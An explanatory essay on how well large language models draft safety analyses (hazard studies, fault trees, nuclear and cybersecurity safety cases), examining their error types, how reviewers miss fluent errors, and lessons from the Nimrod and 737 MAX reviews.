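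"From hallucinations to hazards", a 2026 paper in *Safety Science*, argues that standard LLM benchmarks miss what safety-critical work needs, according to *AI in HAZOP*, a web page by the consultancy SynergenOG. Siddique cites the same paper for the finding that LLMs' performance varied significantly between categories of hazard. If so, an average score could hide a category in which a model is nearly useless.

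Gangopadhyay and colleagues found the same faults across the studies that relied on prompts alone. The LLMs missed rare hazards, repeated themselves, left assumptions unstated and proposed weak controls. Missed hazards are harder to correct than repetition because they may go unnoticed until an accident.

### Hazard analyses by 2026 models

The most informative recent test comes from the car industry. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 records from industrial projects in which certified safety engineers had analysed one malfunction, a car producing drive force when it shouldn't. Each record describes a situation, including the road, the weather, the speeds and the position of other road users. Wu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1,000 held-back records. The models received three solved examples with each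 situation.

The models first had to describe the dangerous event, the resulting harm and the people at risk. Another LLM scored these texts against the engineers' versions, and its scores closely tracked those of certified engineers on a sample of 180. All nine models scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.200 for describing the chain of events leading to the harm.

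Wu and colleagues describe the models' hazard narratives as plausible, which is compatible with that very low score. The narratives read well but often omit bends, slippery surfaces, poor visibility or surrounding traffic, all of which affect whether a driver can avoid a crash. The scoring may be somewhat harsh. In one example, the engineers wrote that the car was going downhill, while the model wrote of a "straight urban road". The situation as printed does not mention a slope, so the model may have lost marks for omitting a detail it was not given.

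The models then had to rate the risk. Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, engineers rate exposure (how likely the situation is to arise), severity (how bad the injuries would be) and controllability (how well the driver or others could avoid the harm). A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. The levels run from A to D, with D the strictest. Below A is a category called QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough. The level determines the safety requirements for the rest of development, so an error in it affects all the later work.

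Wu and colleagues scored the ratings using macro-F1. F1 is calculated from precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each level, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. For comparison, they wrote a few simple rules that use no AI. Under one rule, any situation with a pedestrian or cyclist gets the highest severity, and severity otherwise depends on the difference in speed between the vehicles.

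| Rating | Best LLM result (macro-F1) | Simple rules (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 |
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 |

The best LLM result beats the rules on every measure, but only slightly on severity. Wu and colleagues tried each model with two prompt styles, for a total of 18 combinations. The rules did better than 13 of them on controllability and 5 on ASIL.

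GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 for ASIL and chose the right level in 41.5% of cases. Another model was right in 53.3% of cases but had a lower macro-F1. Accuracy can mislead here because QM is so common in the records that a model can score well by choosing it too often.

A company that accepts too high a rating will spend too much on safety measures. In one case, a pedestrian is crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing down. The engineers judged the situation easy to control and assigned level B, while the model rated it very hard to control and assigned D. The dangerous mistake is to assign QM to a hazard that the engineers rated A, B or C. The models did this in 14.9% of such cases when given only the examples.

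The rate rose to 41.0% when the prompt also told the models to write out their reasoning before answering. For level C, the highest in the collection, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Asking for written reasoning is a standard way to improve an LLM's answers, so a company trying to improve its drafts could make them much less safe. The longer answers would also look more thorough to a reviewer.

People also disagree about these ratings. Two engineers independently reviewed each record for the collection and agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior colleague settled the rest. They were reviewing existing ratings, and engineers rating from scratch would probably agree less often. This disagreement makes the models look a little better, but it's unlikely to account for a gap this large. The weakness with ratings also extends beyond cars. Siddique cites a 2025 study of product safety by Collier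 and colleagues, in which LLMs were adequate at identifying hazards but struggled with numerical risk assessment.

Wu and colleagues supplied the malfunction and the situation in every case, so their test does not measure how many hazards an LLM would miss if it had to find them itself.

These scores can't be compared with the 64% from 2023 to show that LLMs have become worse, because the tasks and measures are completely different. None of these studies ran a 2023 model and a 2026 model on the same hazard analysis. Newer models very probably do better than the ChatGPT of January 2023 did on the water heater, but nobody has shown by how much.

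The software around the models has improved. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents an STPA tool that runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and other models. The tool, rather than the LLM, creates the table, with an empty slot for each combination of controller, command and one of the four ways a command can be unsafe. The LLM has to fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. For the cooling system's controller, which can open or close the valve, the table has eight slots. An LLM working from a single prompt might omit some of them.

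The table can still be incomplete because the LLM itself lists the system's controllers and commands before the tool creates any slots. If it leaves out the maintenance worker who can lock the valve shut, the table will have no slot for that action. With models from five companies, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. These counts don't measure accuracy, since a long list can contain many errors.

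Tetteh and colleagues also ran something close to a recall test, in which the tool analysed its own design and they counted how many of 29 safety principles appeared in the result. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 26, and a weaker pair of models recovered 15. This is weak evidence that better models find more, because the researchers wrote the list of principles, the tool's instructions already contained them, and the scoring program only looked for matching phrases. They also report that the tool appeared to reach full coverage in an earlier trial, but that this result disappeared when they repeated the trial with fixed settings.

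### Fault trees

Fault trees should be easier to score than hazard tables because, once engineers have settled the design and the list of possible failures, a tree's logic is either right or wrong. Two correct trees can still look different, so *Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition* (Kim, Souza and colleagues, Idaho National Laboratory, 2026) proposes comparing the trees' minimal cut sets instead.

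For example, suppose the original cooling system, with two pumps and one valve, also has a power cut in one run out of 200, which stops both pumps. The correct tree now has three cut sets. In the LLM's draft A, the gate above the two pumps is an OR gate instead of an AND gate. Its draft B omits the power cut.

| Tree | Cut sets | Precision | Recall | F1 | Probability of no water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
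| Correct | Valve; both pumps; power | | | | 0.0061 |
| Draft A | Valve; pump 1; pump 2; power | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.026 |
| Draft B | Valve; both pumps | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.0011 |

Draft B scores higher but is more dangerous, because it understates the risk more than fivefold even though everything in it is correct. Draft A overstates the risk about fourfold, and an engineer who knows that either pump is enough would probably notice the wrong gate. A score based on cut sets is therefore most useful alongside the calculated probability.

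Before scoring, Kim and colleagues standardise the event names so that two labels for the same pump failure count as one event. They then count only exact matches and use a separate measure of overlap to examine near matches.

Their drafting tool also prevents the LLM from choosing the gates. The LLM reads a description of the system and lists its functions, arrangements and components. For each component, it selects failure modes from a fixed catalogue. After an engineer reviews the result, fixed rules build the tree, giving components in series an OR gate and redundant ones an AND gate. This should prevent the mistake in draft A as long as the list is right. If the LLM records two pumps as redundant when the plant needs both, and the engineer doesn't notice, the rules will always produce the wrong gate.

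Earlier studies covered much less. Shetiya, Garikapati and Sohoni (2024), in *FTA generation using GenAI with an Autonomy sensor Usecase*, asked Gemini, ChatGPT and Perplexity for a fault tree of a lidar, a laser sensor that self-driving cars use. They judged the drawings by eye. Gemini described a standard tree unrelated to lidar, and ChatGPT's first picture was unreadable. Perplexity came closest, but its diagram used the words AND and OR instead of gate symbols.

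They then switched to having an LLM write code for a diagram program. They compared the three chatbots by whether the output looked like a fault tree. The comparison did not establish whether each gate was logically correct, and it involved no probabilities. In the 2024 version, they nevertheless reported success in showing that prompts could prepare LLMs for fault tree analysis. In the journal version, *Fault Tree Analysis Generation Using Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Shetiya, Garikapati and Sohoni, 2025), they are more modest and acknowledge that the article "does not solve the entire problem".

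Shentu and Trapp (2025) gave the LLM a smaller role, in which an engineer draws the tree and the LLM suggests further causes to add. They applied this to a car's lane-keeping system to show that an LLM can extend a tree's coverage. Their abstract mentions no test of gates or probabilities. Still, they were working on the right problem, because an extra suggestion such as the power cut in the example could make draft B correct, and a bad suggestion takes the engineer only the time needed to reject it.

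LLMs also have difficulty reading large fault trees. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) contains 126 trees with an average of 140 nodes each, and tests whether a model can use them to trace a malfunction in conversation with a simulated user. The best open-source model, DeepSeek-V3.2, succeeded 41.4% of the time. The benchmark tests diagnosis rather than drafting, but a model that can't reliably follow a tree of this size would probably also struggle to extend it consistently.

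Researchers have studied the numbers at the bottom of the tree even less. Some of these are probabilities of human error, which analysts estimate in a human reliability analysis. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 write scenarios in which a tube ruptures in a reactor's steam generator, and then analyse them using this kind of analysis. Two experts in the method reviewed the work independently, and according to the study, the model has substantial knowledge of the field. But Claude was analysing scenarios it had written itself, whereas an analyst at a real plant has to work with procedures and control-room layouts that somebody else designed, and with records that may be incomplete.

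### Safety cases

Safety cases have the weakest accuracy figures of the three kinds of document. The early work is now mainly of historical interest. *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023) examined whether GPT-4 understood Goal Structuring Notation and could generate its elements, but a model can do both and still make a poor argument. Later research turned to more realistic systems. For example, Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Odu, Belle and Wang on generating a safety case for Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system.

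The most detailed recent figures come from cybersecurity, where companies use the same kind of structured argument. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) observe that most earlier tools relied on what the LLM already knew, and so produced arguments that were well-formed but unsound or factually wrong. Their tool uses an LLM agent that repeatedly searches the company's documents, refining its queries, before writing the argument. They tested it on a wildfire monitor made by a small company, Catalink, and ran the model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, locally so that the documents did not have to go to an outside service.

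The tool wrote 70 assurance cases for seven requirements of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. These contained 356 pieces of evidence, of which 307 (86.2%) referred to a source. Ikhwantri and colleagues state that this percentage measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct.

It is generous even as a measure of traceability. The 307 references named 42 different sources, and only 22 of those names had a file extension. Ikhwantri and colleagues attribute this to the untidy records of small companies. That may be right, but a reviewer would still have to work out what the other 20 names refer to. They regard the 49 pieces of evidence without a source as helpful signs of gaps in the company's documentation, but some could equally have source documents that the search failed to find.

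The paper also reports an accuracy of 0.88 for a separate program that judges whether one statement supports another, which was tested on at most 30 pairs of statements. This figure does not measure the accuracy of the assurance cases.

An argument can get a perfect score for citations and still be unsound. In the cooling system's safety case, for example, an automatic check would count Goal 2's citation of the fault tree as complete, even though the tree omits controller failure.

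## Why are errors hard to see in a fluent safety document?

Anyone can see whether a safety document's citations are in place and its diagrams are tidy, but to notice that a fault tree omits a controller failure, a reader has to know about the controller. The best public examples of such errors are in Idaho National Laboratory's February 2026 case study, because it includes nuclear safety analysts' comments on an AI-drafted chapter.

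The chapter, which Microsoft's tool drafted with GPT-4o, describes the plant and summarizes its safety argument. The hypothetical reactor is gas-cooled, and its building can hold reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat. Sinha Roy and colleagues also compared one section with versions written by two newer models.

A reviewer can look for errors by comparing the text with its source, redoing a calculation, or using independent knowledge of the design. Most of the errors in Idaho's draft would have gone unnoticed in at least one of these checks.

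### The errors in Idaho's draft

The most serious published error is one wrong number, the leak limit for a containment building. The building has to hold in radioactive material after an accident, so engineers test it by pressurising it and measuring how much air escapes. The design document allows a leak of 5,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the tool wrote 10,500. A building that leaked 8,000 would pass the test under the draft's limit when it should fail.

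The figure of 10,500 doesn't look wrong, because the unit and the test pressure beside it are both correct and even an experienced nuclear engineer would have no reason to know this building's limit by heart. Redoing the calculations would not reveal the error, because the limit is an input to them. A reviewer who happened to check that number against the design document would find the error in about a minute. The researchers reported the error from their own comparison of the three models. The error isn't among the analysts' comments that Idaho published, although those are only a selection.

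The analysts spotted a power rating of 600 megawatts, thirty times the building's maximum. One suspected that the model had generalised from larger gas-cooled reactors. The draft also included boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which belong to other kinds of reactor. In many water-cooled reactors, operators dissolve boric acid in the cooling water to absorb neutrons and slow the chain reaction. A gas-cooled reactor has no such water, so a safety argument that relied on boric acid would rely on a control the reactor doesn't have.

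Reviewers can catch errors of this kind if they know the design independently of the document, and the boric acid would be obvious to most nuclear engineers. Some of the other borrowed details were closer to the truth. The analysts found values that are typical of gas-cooled reactors but wrong for this one, and a reviewer would need to know this particular design to object to them.

Recalculation can sometimes expose a wrong power rating too. A reviewer can work out the power by multiplying the coolant's flow, heat capacity and temperature rise, if the chapter gives all three. Idaho's draft contained few numbers, so there was little to recalculate.

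Some of those numbers were missing because nobody had settled them. For example, the hypothetical design had no final value for its shutdown margin, which measures how firmly the control system can stop the chain reaction. Other information was in tables and images in the source documents, but the model that indexed the documents could process only text. Both kinds of gap look the same in the finished chapter. A reviewer could find a value that the tool had failed to read by comparing the chapter with the source. To notice that a value is missing from the source as well, the reviewer needs to know what the chapter should contain, or to have a checklist written by someone who does.

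Other passages restated the template, describing what a section of this kind should cover instead of describing the reactor. Readers can easily skim past this because the vocabulary is right and every sentence is on topic. But a reviewer who tries to match each statement to a design document will soon find that the documents contain nothing corresponding to it.

The analysts also found many obvious mistakes in the chapter, including leftover instructions, parts of conversations between the AI agents, first-person comments and acronyms defined repeatedly. Sinha Roy and colleagues reasonably expect newer models and a finished version of the software to remove much of this. But clumsy text also gives reviewers a reason to be careful. If the next version removes the stray comments but keeps a wrong leak limit, the document will look more trustworthy than it is.

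Idaho's project team was not made up of nuclear safety specialists. The researchers count this as an advantage of the tool, but it is also a reason for concern. A certifier who read a well-organised chapter in the correct technical language could once assume that its writer understood reactors. That assumption was never completely safe, and it is much weaker when people outside the field can generate such a chapter.

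### How loose retrieval settings produce plausible text

Some of the generic content came from how the tool searched its sources. The team normally let the tool use only passages that scored at least 80% for relevance. When they lowered the threshold to 20% for one section, the tool added decontamination facilities, secondary control centres and "N+1 redundancy", meaning one more unit than the plant needs. Many nuclear facilities have these features, but the researchers could not clearly tie them to the documents for this one.

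A low relevance threshold lets in passages that have little to do with the request, and the LLM can fill the gaps with general statements from guidance documents or its training. In a description of the cooling system from the earlier examples, "the plant has a spare pump" would look ordinary, but it would be dangerously wrong if the system needs both pumps. Reviewers could catch the error by checking the drawings, but they would first need a reason to doubt the sentence.

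Raising the threshold from 80% to 100% kept the section closer to its sources but removed the wind and snow loads. Limiting the tool to one passage per document made the text read like a standard template. When neighbouring passages did not overlap, the section covered the reactor building well but did not reliably cover the cooling systems.

When given more of the surrounding text, the tool sometimes wrote a placeholder, such as a note that dimensions were still "to be confirmed" from a named engineering report. The researchers counted this change against that setting, but it may have been an improvement, because an engineer will see a placeholder and fill it in.

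These observations are rough because an LLM can produce different text each time from the same settings, and for most settings the researchers judged the output by reading a single run. They generated three samples only when they varied the number of neighbouring passages. The general pattern is plausible, but 80% is not a proven safe threshold. A certifier normally wouldn't know the threshold, because it doesn't appear in the finished document.

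### A section with no wrong facts and no protection system

The researchers gave the same section prompt to two chatbots, ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 and Claude with Sonnet 4.6. They scored each version from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Measure | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
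| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

GPT-5.2 got full marks for factual correctness even though its version did not mention the reactor protection system, which monitors the reactor and shuts it down automatically when something goes wrong. The correctness score, like precision, covered only what the model wrote. A reader would notice the omission only by knowing the design or reading the source documents from start to finish.

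Sinha Roy and colleagues quote Claude's detailed version of the protection system description as an example of good work. It specifies "2-out-of-4" voting, in which any two of four measuring channels can shut the reactor down, but a few lines later it lists three channels, A, B and C. The researchers do not comment on the difference. The mistake may not be Claude's, since "2-out-of-4" is in curly brackets, which may mark a provisional value in the design documents, but someone would have to ask the designers to find out.

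The difference between three and four channels would matter. If each channel independently fails once in 100 demands, a four-channel system would have fewer than two working channels about 4 times in a million demands. For a three-channel system, this would happen about 300 times in a million, or 75 times as often. A reader can find the mismatch by counting, without any source document, but it is easy to miss in a passage full of correct technical terms.

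The scores suggest that newer models would remove many of the errors in the draft. But they cover only one section, and the software around the model also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing GPT-4o.

The analysts estimated, without timing the work, that starting from the draft would save about 50% of the time needed to write the document by hand. Later in the same report, the estimate becomes a "demonstrated" reduction that expert review had "validated". Looking up every number to find errors like the one in the leak limit could take up much of the time saved.

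In Idaho's plan, Sinha Roy and colleagues proposed a stricter test. Analysts who had not worked on the building's approved safety analysis would compare the AI's version with it section by section, and Department of Energy staff would later carry out a mock review under the criteria for real submissions. The comparison was not possible because the case study used a newer document template, for which no approved example was available. The case study also did not include a mock review. The analysts' comments therefore provide examples of errors, but not an error rate or the number of errors the analysts missed.

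### Fault trees that look complete

Recalculating a fault tree exposes some errors but repeats others. In an early trial at the French electricity company EDF, Rychkov, Picoco and Caleca asked Microsoft Copilot for a fault tree of a system that needs at least two of its three components to work (*Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction*, 2024). Such a system fails if any two components fail: A and B, A and C, or B and C. Copilot's tree looked plausible but omitted the combination of B and C.

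If each component fails with probability 0.01, the correct answer is about 0.0003, but Copilot's tree gives about 0.0002. A reviewer can find this mistake by listing the pairs of components. On another attempt, Copilot drew a tree for a system that needs only one of its three components. That tree gives 0.000001, which is 300 times too low. Its logic is correct for a different system, so a reviewer has to compare it with the description to see the problem. Rychkov and colleagues later added that newer models got all of their examples right on the first attempt, so this mistake may be rare now, at least for systems this small.

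A missing common cause is harder to find. Take two pumps, either of which is enough, and suppose that each fails with probability 0.001. (These are better pumps than the ones in the earlier example.) If the failures are independent, then

P(both pumps fail) = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that 10% of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both pumps, such as a bad batch of seals. The simplest way to include this is the beta factor model, which the NRC describes in its handbook for risk analysts. It splits the failure probability Q of each pump into an independent part, (1 − β)Q, and a shared part, βQ. With β = 0.1:

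P(both pumps fail) = (0.9 × 0.001)² + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00000081 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.0001

The second answer is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the first. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared cause. A third pump of the same kind would cut the first answer to one in a billion but leave the second at about one in 10,000, because under this model the shared cause disables the third pump too.

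The faulty tree has an AND gate with "pump 1 fails" and "pump 2 fails" below it, but it omits any common cause that could disable both pumps. It has no loose ends, its gate is correct for independent failures, and both failure probabilities may match the reliability data exactly. Checking the probabilities against that data would then find nothing wrong, and recalculating would give one in a million again. The software described in *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) treats all faults as independent unless an analyst has defined a common cause. The paper gives the example of debris from a burst engine disabling several parts of an aircraft at once, a risk that a list of the parts' failure rates would not show.

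Knowing what the pumps have in common exposes the error. The NRC's handbook refers to an industry standard that requires analysts to consider service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. Some of these are hard to see even for people who know the plant. In 1998, packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee. Their different drives did not protect them because the problem was in a part that both types had.

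People also find common causes difficult to quantify. According to the handbook, there is no guidance on how to weigh the shared factors when grouping components, and the groups in the NRC's own plant models rest largely on the developers' experience. Two competent analysts could therefore disagree about the 10%. If one chose 5% and the other 20%, their answers would differ by a factor of about four. Leaving the common cause out changes the answer by a factor of 100, so it is far better to include a rough estimate.

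*Fault trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) found that people were "quite insensitive" to what had been left out of a fault tree, and that they judged a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches. An LLM that writes at length about pump seals and bearings could similarly draw readers' attention towards the pumps and away from the power supply they share, though nobody appears to have tested this with AI-drafted trees.

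### Does confident wording make readers less careful?

Safety documents are full of flat statements such as "the total leak rate shall be less than 5,500". Engineers write this way because a requirement has to be definite, but it means that a wrong number appears in the same form as a right one.

Several experiments suggest that readers judge accuracy by wording, and that wording is a poor guide. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had models answer exam questions and express how sure they were. About 15% of the answers that GPT-4o worded with strong confidence were wrong across five languages, and 11% were wrong in English. Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely on plain statements, with no expression of confidence, even more than on emphatic ones. Safety documents are normally written in plain statements.

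Length has a similar effect. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people answers from older models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. People who read long explanations scored 0.54, and people who saw only the answer and a few words about its certainty scored 0.57, a difference too small to mean much. The models' internal probabilities scored much higher, at about 0.75 to 0.78, but readers normally don't see them. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to these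 probabilities, people's ratings became more accurate, so cautious wording can help if it appears where the model is less certain.

The experiment closest to the problem of omissions concerns moral judgements. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) inserted one kind of error into each of a set of AI-written explanations. They then showed 800 people one explanation each and asked whether its reasoning contained a mistake.

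| Explanation | Share of readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% |
| Important step left out | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Readers caught contradictions and invented content far more often than omissions, probably because an omission leaves nothing on the page to notice. Readers who missed an error trusted the system about as much as those who had read a flawless explanation. When the wording was hedged, 50.4% of readers reported an error, compared with 40.5% when it was confident. These averages appear to include the flawless explanations, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms.

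In *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of answers written with retrieval, people compared pairs in which one answer was objectively better, and they did not always trust the better answer more.

The participants in these studies were mostly members of the public with no special knowledge of the subject and little reason to read closely, so the results don't measure how a certifier reads a hazard analysis. Idaho's analysts noticed the 600 megawatts and the boric acid, which most of the public would have missed. But expertise helps less when a number is plausible and only the design document can confirm it. An expert may then rely on the same cues as everyone else. Experiments on people who review AI-generated work are a more direct test.

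### Citations that do not support the claim

A citation can solve the problem of the leak limit by taking the reviewer to the right document, but only if that document supports the claim. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026), a paper on checking citations automatically, uses four labels that suit safety documents well. Here they are applied to the claim "either pump alone can cool the vessel at full load".

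| Label | What the cited document might contain |
|---|---|
| Supported | A test in which each pump alone kept the vessel cool at full load |
| Overstate | A test in which one pump kept it cool at half load |
| Topical match | A maintenance manual for the pumps, with no cooling test |
| Irrelevant | An inspection record for the fire doors |

An automatic check that a document exists would pass all four. The half-load test is the most dangerous, because a reviewer who opens the report will find a successful test of the right pump and may stop reading.

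AI answers based on web searches often misrepresent the real sources they cite. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten models and found that 30.6% distorted real, accessible sources. The rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% across models. GPT-5 was good at choosing suitable sources but misrepresented them in 42.3% of its citations. Claude Haiku distorted sources least often but drew more on unsuitable ones, such as blogs.

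The exact rates deserve some caution because another LLM judged the citations. It agreed well with human judges on a sample, but the result depends heavily on how strict the checker is. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran different checkers on the same AI-written answers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, and the checkers disagreed about which ones were bad. A supplier that advertises a low rate should therefore say which checker it used.

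The problem also appears in technical fields. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI agents on biomedical questions and found that nearly all the papers they cited existed. One LLM judge found that 15.9% of those citations did not support the claim, and another found 10.6%. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support elsewhere in the papers.

A tool like Idaho's searches a fixed set of project documents, so it won't cite a blog. It can still cite a real document for a statement the document doesn't support, and a real citation would not reveal Gordian's confusion between safety limits and operating ranges. Nobody appears to have published how often AI-drafted safety analyses cite documents that don't support their claims.

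Citations can themselves make readers trust a text. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and saw answers with zero, one or five citations. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random ones taken from other people's questions, though they trusted answers with relevant links most. They did not trust answers with five citations more than answers with one.

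Participants checked the citations in only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. Moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address counted as checking, so participants must have read the sources even less often. Certifiers have a professional duty to check and would surely do better, but they have hundreds of pages to review, and the form of the citations affects how many they have time to check. In Idaho's comparison, Claude gave a document and section number for each piece of technical information, while GPT-5.2 put a list of documents at the end. A reviewer can look up the leak limit almost at once from Claude's citation, but GPT-5.2's list requires finding the right document and then searching it, for every number in the chapter.

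## How well did review work when people wrote the analyses?

People have also written safety analyses with serious errors that reviewers approved, so comparing AI drafts with perfect ones would be unfair. The two best-documented cases come from aviation, where official investigators studied the analyses after aircraft had crashed. These cases show how review can fail but not how often, because investigators rarely scrutinize the safety case of an aircraft that hasn't crashed.

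### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, published by the British regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, describes the most likely sequence. A fuel tank overflowed through a valve, and the fuel ran back along the outside of the fuselage, seeped into a compartment and touched a hot-air duct. The valve and the duct were both working as designed, so a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) can miss this kind of accident.

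A safety case was supposed to prevent the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. Since 2002, regulations had required one for every military aircraft, to find and control potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. The Nimrod safety case cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's project team for the aircraft carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

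BAE Systems left 40% of the Nimrod's hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", according to the executive summary of Haddon-Cave's review, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct, was both open and unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave the misleading impression at handover meetings in 2004 that the work was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team did not read them carefully and later rated H73 "tolerable".

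A reviewer needed no engineering knowledge to find this gap, only the patience to open the reports and count. Other errors required someone who knew the aircraft:

| According to the safety case | In reality | Who could have known |
|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither | Anyone who inspected the aircraft |
| The hot-air duct was in use only during engine start | It was routinely in use throughout the flight | Aircrew |
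| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some sections had none | Maintenance staff |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 | Maintenance staff |

The false claim in the first row resembles the errors in Idaho's AI draft, which included plausible safety features that the researchers could not trace to the design. The Military Aviation Authority adds that the claim could have discouraged people from thinking further about a fire. Aircrew at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, could have corrected the second row, but they did not know that the safety case existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

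Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Writing the safety case therefore became "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise". He also complained that other military safety cases were too long and hard to understand, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and often came from consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. He said their writers argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. He wanted the ministry to bring the work in-house, shorten the documents and rename them "risk cases".

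Tim Kelly, a safety case researcher at the University of York, described one of the problems in 2008. A writer can easily claim that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and cite the hazard log as evidence. A reader who followed such a citation for the Nimrod would have found a genuine hazard log in which two fifths of the hazards were still open.

Critics of safety cases sometimes conclude too much from the Nimrod accident. Haddon-Cave called the ministry's system of safety cases ineffective and wasteful, but he blamed the loss on a bad safety case and believed a good one would have prevented it. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* instead describes him as treating the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Wilkinson, reviewing a critical paper by Leveson, objects that it gives the Nimrod too much weight and does not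 show that safety cases fail in general. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) take seriously the risk of confirmation bias, in which people look for evidence that the system is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. They also point out that nobody has established whether most safety activities work or are worth their cost, because this is very hard to measure.

### The 737 MAX safety assessment

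At the Nimrod handover, the reviewers had the documents but did not read them. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the regulator did not get a complete picture from the documents, and some of the analysis was wrong even though it followed official guidance.

Boeing had given the aircraft a new software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the nose pointing too steeply into the oncoming air, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down. A single faulty sensor could trigger it, and did so on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

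Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't, and rated this "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The rating determines how strict the safety requirements are. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, traced this rating to assumptions about pilots. Boeing assumed that they would easily recognise the movement MCAS caused, counter it immediately with the normal controls and, if it continued, follow the existing procedure for a tail surface that moves by itself.

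Boeing tested this with pilots in a simulator by moving the tail surface directly, without simulating the faulty sensor. In flight, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake, a warning that the aircraft may be about to stall, and set off alerts about conflicting speed and altitude readings. The real crews therefore had to recognise several problems at once, rather than the single problem the simulator pilots faced. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, the nose-down command came more than 20 times in about six minutes.

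On the same aircraft's previous flight, another crew had the same fault and landed safely after the captain switched off the electric controls for the tail surface, so Boeing's assumptions were not absurd. But even that crew did not respond as Boeing had expected, and the NTSB found that the two crews that crashed did not either.

These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. A reviewer who only checked them against the rules would have missed the problem, because finding it required asking what else the pilots would see and hear when the sensor failed.

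MCAS also changed during development. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing first designed it for certain high-speed turns and then modified it for low speeds, and it went from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive". Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities conducted the review.

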